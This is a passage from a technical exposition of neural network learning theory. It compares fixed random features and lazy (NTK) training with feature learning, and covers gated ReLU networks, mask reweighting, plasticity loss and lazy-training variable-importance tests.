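where s measures the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel, and s = 1 for functions in the kernel's own space. For d = 10 and s = 1, the exponent is −11/21, the rate given earlier for a network that starts at zero. The much slower rate of n^(−3/13) for unpaired random starts corresponds to s = 3/11, because the random starting function is rough.

As d grows, the exponent for s = 1 approaches −½, but this favourable rate applies to fewer functions because the condition s = 1 becomes stricter. With d = 100, the smoothness condition above requires 50 bounded derivatives.

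### Polynomial degree, width and data

Ghorbani and colleagues prove rigorous versions of the counting argument for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. When width is limited, as described earlier, gradient features can fit polynomials one degree higher than output-layer features can. They also study infinite width with limited data. If the number of samples n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with some margin, where d is the input dimension, then no kernel method whose kernel depends only on the inner product of the inputs can fit anything above degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression fits everything up to that degree, even with a penalty close to zero.

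For d = 100, the thresholds have these orders of magnitude, ignoring constants:

| Degree to fit | Width, gradient features | Width, output-layer features | Training inputs, either kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

The table assumes a ReLU with a shifted threshold, because the plain ReLU without biases cannot fit a cubic. Gradient features need fewer units for each degree, but not fewer trainable weights or training inputs. With the same number of trainable weights, though, evaluating the gradient-feature model takes about d times fewer operations, because the d weights of each unit share one gate.

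The same limit on the number of training inputs applies to fully connected networks of any depth while their training is lazy, because their kernels also depend only on the inner product. Adding layers therefore does not help such a network learn x₁³ − 3x₁ from fewer than about d³ examples.

In simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, the gradient-feature model did no better than a constant guess on a sum of such cubic terms. Ghorbani and colleagues then pointed the hidden vectors along the coordinate axes and fitted only the output weights, which brought the error well below the constant guess's. Choosing those directions required knowing that the target is a sum of one-coordinate functions. Good fixed features exist for this task, but random directions in 50 dimensions are rarely close to the ones needed.

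Yehudai and Shamir prove that a wide two-layer network with a suitable analytic activation, trained by stochastic gradient descent, does almost as well as the best polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients. For fixed k, the required width is polynomial in d, but it is enormous even for small k. For k = 2 and d = 100, their formula gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ units, whereas the approximation theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues requires a width of order 100 when data are unlimited.

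All these thresholds assume evenly spread inputs, which is a serious restriction because photographs, for example, vary much more in some directions than in others. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if inputs lie close to a subspace of dimension d₁, the thresholds may depend on d₁ instead of d. For 784-pixel images that vary mostly in 20 directions, the threshold for quadratic functions would then fall from about 600,000 inputs to 400.

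### A single ReLU neuron

The target max(0, w*·x), a single ReLU neuron, shows how fixing the gates limits what a model can represent. A network with one trainable hidden unit can represent this target exactly, but a linear predictor with fixed random gates has to approximate its kink with many kinks in other directions.

Approximating the neuron to moderate accuracy is not especially hard. For standard normal inputs, the best linear function leaves 27% of the neuron's variance unexplained, the best quadratic 3.3% and the best polynomial of degree 4 1.4%. By the theorems of Ghorbani and colleagues, a width between d and d² therefore leaves an error of about 27% with output-layer features and 3.3% with gradient features when d is large. Fitting the fourth-degree part with gradient features takes at least order d³ units, or a million for d = 100. Each further improvement requires a higher degree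 and multiplies the required number of units by another factor of d².

Yehudai and Shamir prove that the cost becomes exponential in d when the accuracy requirement is strict enough. Their inputs are standard normal, and their target is max(0, w*·x + b*) with a weight vector of length d³ and a bias b* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. For r features f_i with coefficients u_i, if the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then

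r · max_i |u_i| ≥ exp(c·d)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0, with high probability over the random features. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore be exponential in d.

The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons that share a direction but have different biases, producing a zigzag wave that oscillates rapidly along that direction. In high dimensions, two such waves in random directions have almost no correlation. Any fixed function can therefore correlate noticeably with only a tiny fraction of them, and its average squared correlation with them is exponentially small in d. The same holds for a combination of r features with moderate coefficients, unless r is exponentially large. If a few features with moderate coefficients could approximate every neuron in a wave, they could also approximate the wave, so at least one of the neurons must be hard to approximate.

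The proof assumes little about the features. They may come from a network of any depth or from a kernel evaluated at sampled points, provided their distribution does not depend on the target and their size is at most exponential in d. If each feature multiplies the input by a random matrix and then applies some function, the result holds for every direction of w*. A more general version covers the gradient features x_j·1{w_r·x > 0}, but it proves only that some direction is hard.

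The accuracy requirement of 1/50 is much stricter than it looks. With a weight vector of length d³ and a small bias, the target's mean square is d⁶/2, so for d = 100 an error of 1/50 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the mean square. Yehudai and Shamir note that the weight vector can be shortened if the permitted error is also made smaller. The theorem therefore does not rule out a relative error of a few per cent at a width of order d, and it does not show that random features fail on single neurons at the accuracy most applications need.

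The condition on the coefficients leaves open whether a modest number of features with huge coefficients could succeed. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that they could not. The question hardly matters for lazy training. If the weights move a total distance B from their starting values, no coefficient changes by more than B/√m. With md features, the product in the theorem is then at most about d√m·B for the learned change. This bound is exponential only if the network is exponentially wide or the weights move exponentially far, and neither is possible for a network that trains in a reasonable time.

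Gradient descent on a real network escapes the bound because its features depend on the target. For standard normal inputs, the average of the target times the input is

E[max(0, w*·x + b*)·x] = P(w*·x + b* > 0)·w*.

A simple average over the data therefore gives the direction of w*, and gradients contain averages of this kind. Each gradient step can turn a unit's boundary towards the target's, so one trained unit can do what would take exponentially many random ones. Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that gradient methods learn a single neuron. They acknowledge that these proofs usually leave out the bias, but do not expect it to be a real obstacle. The formula supports this expectation as long as the neuron is active on a reasonable share of inputs. However, the hard neuron in their theorem has a bias, so the theorem and the learning proofs do not yet cover exactly the same target.

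### Learning patterns from structured data

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove a separation for data that resemble images made of parts. Each input is the sum of a subset of D patterns, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The label, +1 or −1, depends only on how many of k relevant patterns are present, and the learner does not know which patterns are relevant. Each relevant pattern has the same positive correlation with the label, and each background pattern appears independently with probability p.

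For fixed features, suppose we choose N features with values between −1 and 1 before seeing any data, and fit a linear predictor whose weight vector has length at most B. If k is odd and lies between 3 and D/16, some task in this family gives a hinge loss of at least

p·(1 − √(2N)·B/2^k).

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f) for label y and output f. The proof uses parity labels, which depend on whether the number of relevant patterns present is odd or even. The parities of different sets of patterns are uncorrelated when all patterns are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, so a modest set of features cannot capture all of them. In the hard tasks, a share p of the inputs is drawn this way, and the remaining inputs supply the correlation that helps the network.

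For the same family, Shi and colleagues prove that gradient descent trains a two-layer network to any chosen loss ε. The network has trainable biases and an activation that levels off at 1. The proof requires p to be at least of order k²/D, k to exceed a power of log D, and the width to be at least D and at least of order k¹²/ε^(3/2).

The network learns the relevant patterns mainly in the first gradient step. A unit's gradient is an average of label times input over the inputs that activate it. Its component along each relevant pattern is proportional to that pattern's correlation with the label, and its components along background patterns are close to zero. All units with a useful gradient therefore turn towards plus or minus the sum of the relevant patterns. Many small background components can still add up to a large error, but a second step reduces them relative to the relevant ones.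 The remaining steps mainly fit a classifier to the improved features.

In a simulation with k = 5 relevant patterns out of 100, a classifier trained on the features after one step had about 52% accuracy, while one trained on the features after two steps had almost 100%. After two steps, the best-aligned units had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the sum of the relevant patterns. The fully trained network also reached high test accuracy, while the NTK and random-feature versions of the same network did significantly worse.

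The simulation illustrates the mechanism better than it tests the lower bound. With k = 5, 2^k is only 32, so the bound is zero for the 150,000 gradient features of a 300-unit network unless the weight vector is shorter than 0.06. The two theorems also show that k must be large before fixed features need more dimensions than the network's guarantee needs units. For B = 1,000 and k = 31, ignoring constants in the guarantee, fixed features need at least 6 × 10¹¹ dimensions to halve the bound, while the network needs 8 × 10¹⁷ units. At k = 61, the fixed-feature requirement, which grows exponentially in k, is 7 × 10²⁹ dimensions and exceeds the network's polynomial requirement of 3 × 10²¹ units.

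Shi and colleagues also tested whether the structure of the inputs matters by making every pattern appear independently with probability ½. The average of label times input then no longer identifies the relevant patterns, at least for parity labels, and all three methods did about as well as random guessing. A third theorem shows that without this structure, no efficient algorithm that relies on noisy averages over the data, including the usual mini-batch gradient descent, can learn the whole family. Moving gates are therefore an advantage only when the data contain information about where to move them.

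*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023), by the same researchers, generalises the argument. If a small network can solve a task using only directions that the first gradients are likely to produce, then gradient descent on a larger network can find a solution of similar quality. The larger network's required width is polynomial in the size of the small network. The paper applies the result to mixtures of Gaussians and to parities, among other tasks.

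### Where fixed features hold up

These lower bounds all concern targets that are poorly matched to the kernel. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the general rule that generalisation in lazy training depends on how well the kernel's spectrum matches the task, and that learning features can greatly reduce the data required when the initial match is poor. Learning features helps little when the match is already good.

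For example, if the target is quadratic and 100,000 noiseless training inputs are spread evenly in 100 dimensions, the sample size is ten times d², and kernel ridge regression should have close to zero error according to the theory for large d. A network that learns features could succeed with fewer inputs, but at this sample size it can barely reduce the error further. Similarly, the lower bound of Shi and colleagues is proportional to p, so it does not rule out a small loss for fixed features when background patterns are rare. They say they cannot prove an advantage for networks in that case.

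Zhang and colleagues identify a setting where training outside the lazy regime gives no advantage over linear regression. If the target is odd, the input distribution is symmetric and the starting weights are small, a two-layer ReLU network without biases learns like a linear network, but at half the speed.

There is also a worst-case argument for the kernel. Bietti and Mairal compare the NTK with two-layer networks that select their units using a penalty that favours few active ones. When all we know about a function is that it changes at a bounded rate, the available approximation guarantee is better for the NTK. Selecting units helps when the target depends on only a few directions, but has no benefit without such structure.

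On real data, the comparison depends on the task in the same way. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiments, random fixed gates reduced accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits but much more on colour photographs.

*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) cites a growing number of experiments in which regression with a network's tangent kernel often predicts better than the network itself. But these experiments compute the kernel after training, when the gates have already adapted to the data. They show that a linear predictor with good features can compete with a network, but they don't show how often random gates are good enough.

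## Replacing random gates with chosen or learned ones

A linear predictor's training problem stays convex with any gates that remain fixed while the weights change, so the gates need not be random. One can instead list the gates that matter for the training data, weight them by usefulness, or take them from a trained network.

### Gated ReLU networks

A gated ReLU network gives each hidden unit two vectors. The gate vector h_r determines whether the unit is active, and the weight vector w_r determines its output when it is:

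f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r · 1{h_r·x > 0} · (w_r·x).

With the gate vectors and output signs fixed, this function is linear in W for any width and any step size, because changing w_r cannot flip a gate. If each h_r equals the starting weights of unit r, the model is exactly the linearised network. Setting h_r = w_r gives an ordinary ReLU network, so a gated network can represent any function that an ordinary one of the same width can. But gradient descent cannot find good gate vectors, because a small change in h_r almost never changes the output, so the gradient with respect to h_r is zero.

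Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) introduced this model in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, drawing the gate vectors from a normal distribution. Because the gates stay fixed during training, a proof of convergence only has to show that the n feature vectors are linearly independent. For random inputs on a sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², they prove that a width of order (n/d)·log n is enough. They compare this with order n⁶ in Du and colleagues' theorem and order n²/d in the best earlier result, which was for smooth activations. The constants are conservative. With 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, their condition requires more than 13,800 units, though 10 might be enough because they already have 1,000 weights, one per input.

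The required width can be smaller when the labels have structure. If the inputs form tight clusters and the target is linear within each cluster, the width depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of inputs. The clusters have to be small enough that no gate boundary cuts through one, and the theorem's limit on their size is severe. For 10 clusters in 415 dimensions and a failure parameter of 0.05, the theorem requires about 3,400 units and a cluster radius below 10⁻⁷.

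Fiat and colleagues also prove two results relating gated networks to ordinary ones. The first assumes the hinge loss and initial outputs between −1 and 1. The loss then has slope −y with respect to the output on every input, so the initial gradient depends only on the gates, inputs and labels. A gated network is therefore exactly as likely as an ordinary one to start with a tiny gradient.

The second result applies when no weight vector of a wide ReLU network moves further than ε from its start. The best gated network with the same starting gates then has a loss that exceeds the ReLU network's by at most a term proportional to √ε. For 100 input dimensions and output weights of ±1, this term is about 6 at ε = 0.01 and falls to 0.1 only at about ε = 3 × 10⁻⁶. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of network behaved alike in some cases and differently in others. The paper does not claim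 that gated networks are preferable in practice, and notes that using the same vector for the gate and the weights sometimes steers training in a better direction.

Better gate vectors cannot remove the restriction on odd functions, which applies for any choice of h_r unless the units have biases.

### Listing every useful gate

During fitting, a gate vector matters only through the gates it produces on the n training inputs. We can call this list of n gates a mask. (An activation pattern lists the gates of all m units on one input.) The two training inputs of the four-unit example, x and x', allow four masks:

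| Mask on x and x' | Units with this mask | Share of random gate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 29.5% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 20.5% |
| (0, 1) | none | 20.5% |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 29.5% |

If we give every mask i its own weight vector w_i, we can fit all of them at once by minimising

Σ_j (y_j − Σ_i M_ij (w_i·x_j))² + λ Σ_i ‖w_i‖,

where M_ij is the gate of mask i on training input j. The penalty is called a group lasso. It adds up the lengths of the weight vectors without squaring them, which sets many of the vectors to exactly zero.

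This penalty follows from ordinary weight decay on both layers. Multiplying a unit's hidden vector w by a positive number c and dividing its output weight a by c leaves the unit's contribution to the network's output unchanged. Over all such rescalings, the smallest value of ‖w‖² + a² is 2|a|‖w‖, which is twice the length of the vector a·w.

In the example, suppose the starting output is zero and λ is close to zero. The exact fit with the lowest penalty uses only the mask (1, 0), with the weight vector (0.6, 0.8) of length 1. Using only the mask (1, 1) would require the vector (0.83, 0.63), of length 1.04.

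In *Fixing the NTK*, Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) trace this approach to a 2020 paper by Pilanci and Ergen, which recast training an ordinary ReLU network with weight decay as a convex problem. That version gives each mask two weight vectors, one for each output sign, and requires both vectors to produce that mask. The vector (0.6, 0.8) fails this requirement because its inner product with x' is 0.28, so a ReLU unit with these weights would be active on x' too.

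The gated version drops the constraints. Cone decomposition can then turn its solution into an ordinary ReLU network. It replaces each fitted vector with two vectors that satisfy the constraints and whose difference has the same effect on the training inputs as the fitted vector. In the example, one of the two is zero and the other is (0.83, 0.63), so the total length rises from 1 to 1.04.

### How many masks there are

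Let r be the rank of the matrix of training inputs, which is at most the smaller of n and d. For inputs in general position, the number of masks is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, i) for i from 0 to r − 1. For fixed r, this grows as n^(r−1), which is within the upper bound of order n^r that Dwaraknath and colleagues use. For 100 inputs, there are 200 masks in two dimensions and 7.9 million in five. For 1,000 inputs in ten dimensions, there are about 5 × 10²¹.

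Convolutional networks have fewer masks because each filter covers only a small patch. With 3×3 filters on a single channel, the rank is at most 9 for images of any size, but the bound on the number of masks for 1,000 images is still of order 10²⁷.

Practitioners therefore draw gate vectors at random and keep one for each distinct mask. The problem stays convex, but its solution is optimal only among the sampled masks. Sampling is also more likely to find masks that many vectors produce. Four random vectors have a 40% chance of missing the mask (0, 1), and the four-unit example does miss it. In high dimensions, a useful mask can be so rare that no feasible sample will contain it.

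### The NTK as a weighted sum of masks

Each mask defines a masking kernel on the training inputs, which equals the inner product of two inputs if the mask is open on both and zero otherwise. Dwaraknath and colleagues prove that the infinite-width Gram matrix is the sum of these kernels, each weighted by the probability that a random gate vector produces its mask. In the example, the diagonal entry for x is 0.295 + 0.205 = 0.5, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.28 · 0.295 ≈ 0.083, as before.

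These weights depend on the inputs but not on the targets. If we swapped the targets of x and x', the most useful mask would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the NTK would still give each mask a weight of 20.5%.

Multiple kernel learning uses the targets to choose the kernel weights. It looks for the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that give kernel ridge regression the lowest penalised training error. Dwaraknath and colleagues show that fitting the gated network with weight decay and all masks is equivalent to this problem. The NTK weights are one candidate, so the optimal weights do at least as well on this training objective.

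### Finding the weights by iterative reweighting

The algorithm relies on the identity

‖w‖ = min over η > 0 of ½(‖w‖²/η + η),

where the minimum is at η = ‖w‖. For fixed η_i, the group lasso therefore becomes ridge regression with a separate penalty for each mask, and for fixed w_i, the best η_i is simply the length of w_i. One alternates between the two:

1. Set each η_i to the share of random gate vectors that produce mask i.
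2. Compute the Gram matrix K = Σ_i η_i K_i, where K_i is the masking kernel of mask i.
3. Solve (K + (λ/2)I)α = y.
4. Compute the weight vectors w_i = η_i Σ_j α_j M_ij x_j.
5. Set η_i to √(‖w_i‖² + ε), where a small ε prevents division by zero.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The first pass is ridge regression with the NTK. If we ignore ε, each later pass multiplies η_i by the length of Σ_j α_j M_ij x_j, so a mask gains weight when this length exceeds 1. In the earlier pseudocode for fitting, G now has one column per mask, and G Gᵀ/m becomes G diag(η) Gᵀ. The same change applies to the kernel values for new inputs.

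The published pseudocode sets η_i to √(‖w_i‖ + ε), which does not match the derivation. This update would minimise a penalty on ‖w_i‖^1.5, which shrinks the weight vectors without setting any to zero.

With λ = 0.2 in the example, the first pass gives outputs of 0.830 on x and 0.023 on x'. The weight of mask (1, 1) rises to 0.487 and that of (1, 0) to 0.348, while that of (0, 1) falls to 0.048. With further passes, only (1, 0) remains, the outputs approach 0.9 and 0, and the group-lasso objective falls from 0.206 after the first pass to 0.190.

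Dwaraknath and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a one-dimensional task with five training points, where they could list all ten masks. Starting from the NTK weights, it reached the optimum that a general convex solver had found. The resulting function matched that of a 100-unit ReLU network trained by gradient descent, while the NTK gave an overly smooth curve. The algorithm also reached the optimum on a task with ten five-dimensional inputs and targets generated by a random gated network.

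They then compared test accuracy on 33 small classification data sets with at most 1,000 examples each, using a quarter of each set for testing. Reweighting did better than the NTK on 19, equally well on 7 and worse on 7. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 73.6% for the NTK. Many of the test sets are tiny, though. On a data set with 102 examples, an improvement from 73.1% to 84.6% corresponds to about three test inputs. Both methods also scored only 26.6% on a two-class data set of congressional votes, far worse than guessing, so there may be a problem with the setup.

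### What "best on the training set" leaves open

The optimality result applies only to the penalised training error. Choosing weights using the labels gives the model more freedom, which can also increase overfitting.

A mask also doesn't determine whether a gate is open on new inputs. In the example, the gate vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1) both have the mask (1, 0), so they give the same training objective, and both allow an exact fit with the weight vector (0.6, 0.8). On the new input (0, 1), however, the first gate is open and the prediction is 0.8, while the second is closed and the prediction is 0.

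Dwaraknath and colleagues bound the error at the training inputs when a ReLU network generated the targets and each target has normal noise with standard deviation σ. If the loss is averaged over the n training inputs and the penalty is λ = tσ‖X‖_F/n, the mean squared distance between the predictions and the noiseless targets is at most 2λ Σ_i ‖w*_i‖ with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/8), where w*_i are the true weights and ‖X‖_F² is the sum of all squared input entries. They derive no guarantee for new inputs.

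The proof wrongly assumes that masking out some inputs cannot lengthen the noise-weighted sum of the inputs. Removing terms that cancelled others can lengthen it. A union bound over all p masks repairs the proof if we replace t with √(t² + 8 ln p). For 10,000 inputs of length 1 in 100 dimensions, with σ = 0.1, t = 5 and true weights of total length 1, this change raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.13.

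### Gates from a trained network

Sampling and reweighting can only use hyperplanes drawn without looking at the labels. Training an ordinary ReLU network moves the hyperplanes, and one can then compute the gradient features at the trained weights. In a two-layer network with fixed output signs, the formula for the features stays the same, so training on the labels changes only the gates, which determine which units are active on each input. In a deeper network, the features also contain the trained weights of other layers.

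By the homogeneity identity, the trained network's output is the inner product of these new features with the trained weights. The network is therefore a linear predictor in these features, so an unpenalised least-squares fit on them has a training error no larger than the network's. This bound need not hold for features computed at the starting weights.

Gates don't always need full training. In a simulation by Shi and colleagues, two gradient steps were enough. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiment on colour photographs, new weights gave much higher accuracy with fully trained gates than with random ones.

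The disadvantage of learned gates is that the feature space depends on the labels. Bounds like that of Arora and colleagues assume the kernel is fixed before the labels are known, so they do not apply if the same labels determine both the gates and the fit. Training the gates on one half of the data and fitting the linear predictor on the other half solves this, because the features then do not depend on the labels used in the fit.

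### Frozen gates and the loss of plasticity

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use frozen starting gates to diagnose loss of plasticity, in which training on many tasks in a row leaves a network less able to learn new ones. They train only the hidden weights of a linearised ReLU network, taking K gradient steps per task and starting each task from the previous task's weights.

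With squared error and step size η, K gradient descent steps multiply the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by (1 − ηλ)^K. To shrink the error to a fraction γ, the eigenvalue must be at least about ln(1/γ)/(ηK). For 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and γ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.069. A task is learnable in the available time only if little of its starting error lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below the threshold.

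Each task in the test shuffles the pixels of all MNIST images in a new way. Shuffling preserves the inner products of the images and the distribution of the random gate vectors, so the infinite-width kernel is the same for every task. The kernel alone therefore cannot explain why later tasks become harder.

With cross-entropy, the speed of learning also depends on the current predictions. For two classes, the method multiplies each entry of the Gram matrix by √(p(1 − p)) for each of its two inputs, where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99. In a linearised network with 1,000 hidden units, training accuracy followed the number of eigenvalues above the threshold in this weighted matrix. The same count for the unweighted matrix stayed fairly flat.

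Prakash and colleagues attribute the decline to low-rank features that accumulate over earlier tasks. This model's features never change, so they cannot be the cause here. The decline must come from the factors p(1 − p), and so from confident predictions carried over from earlier tasks. A network can therefore lose plasticity even if no gate flips, and better gates alone may not prevent it. For ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues propose a penalty that combines weight decay with a term that keeps the rank of the hidden activations high. It preserved plasticity in all four of their benchmarks.

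### Testing which inputs matter

In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) linearise a classifier around its trained weights to estimate how much worse it would predict without a given input variable. The direct method retrains the network without each variable in turn, which is slow.

The method trains the full network once. For each variable, it replaces its values with their mean and computes the gradient features of the modified inputs at the trained weights. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty then finds the change in weights that best adapts the network to the missing variable. The method applies this change to the real network and compares its held-out loss with the original network's. A standard significance test determines whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

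A simulation used 5,000 examples with ten variables, nine of which affected the label through a nonlinear function. The method detected each of the nine in at least 96% of runs and wrongly flagged the tenth in 4.7%, close to the intended 5%. Ordinary logistic regression detected three of the nine in less than 5% of runs. Those three enter the function only through x² or exp(|x|), so they have no linear effect.

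On MNIST images of eights and nines, Singh and colleagues compared three estimates of how much the bottom half of the image matters. Retraining gave 0.075, their method gave 0.129, and replacing the pixels with their mean without any adjustment gave 1.050. The final fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. But choosing the ridge penalty required 30 additional fits, so the whole procedure probably took longer than retraining.

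The theory behind the test assumes that the kernel's eigenvalues decay quickly, which earlier work proved only at the starting weights. Singh and colleagues argue that the weights of a very wide network stay near their start, and they observe fast decay in a simulation. But their theorem also requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n/log n, which is about 8 for n = 5,000 examples, while their network has about 3,000 weights. The theorem therefore requires a network far too small for their argument about decay to apply.

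### Choosing the gates

To test whether the gates are limiting performance, one can fit two linear predictors of the same width, one with the starting gates and one with the trained gates, and compare them on held-out data. If they perform equally well, better gates are unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to look at the penalty, the amount of data or the architecture.

| Gates | Role of the labels | Main cost | Suitable when |
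|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Solving one n×n system | The target is smooth, or a guarantee requires a kernel fixed in advance |
| Distinct sampled masks, equally weighted | None | Drawing vectors and removing duplicates | The data have low rank, so a sample can include most masks |
| Reweighted masks | Decide how much each mask counts | Solving an n×n system in every pass | The data set is small and a few of the sampled masks carry most of the signal |
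| Trained | Move the hyperplanes | Training a network first | The useful hyperplanes are too rare to find by sampling |

Removing duplicate masks changes the predictor even without reweighting. Random gates weight each mask by how often it occurs, whereas keeping one copy of each gives rare masks as much weight as common ones. Both versions are therefore worth comparing on held-out data before using the labels to reweight the masks.

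When the gates come from a trained network, that network is already available and often predicts well by itself. A linear refit is then most useful for running many related fits, as in the variable-importance test, or for posing a convex problem whose solution does not depend on the optimiser.
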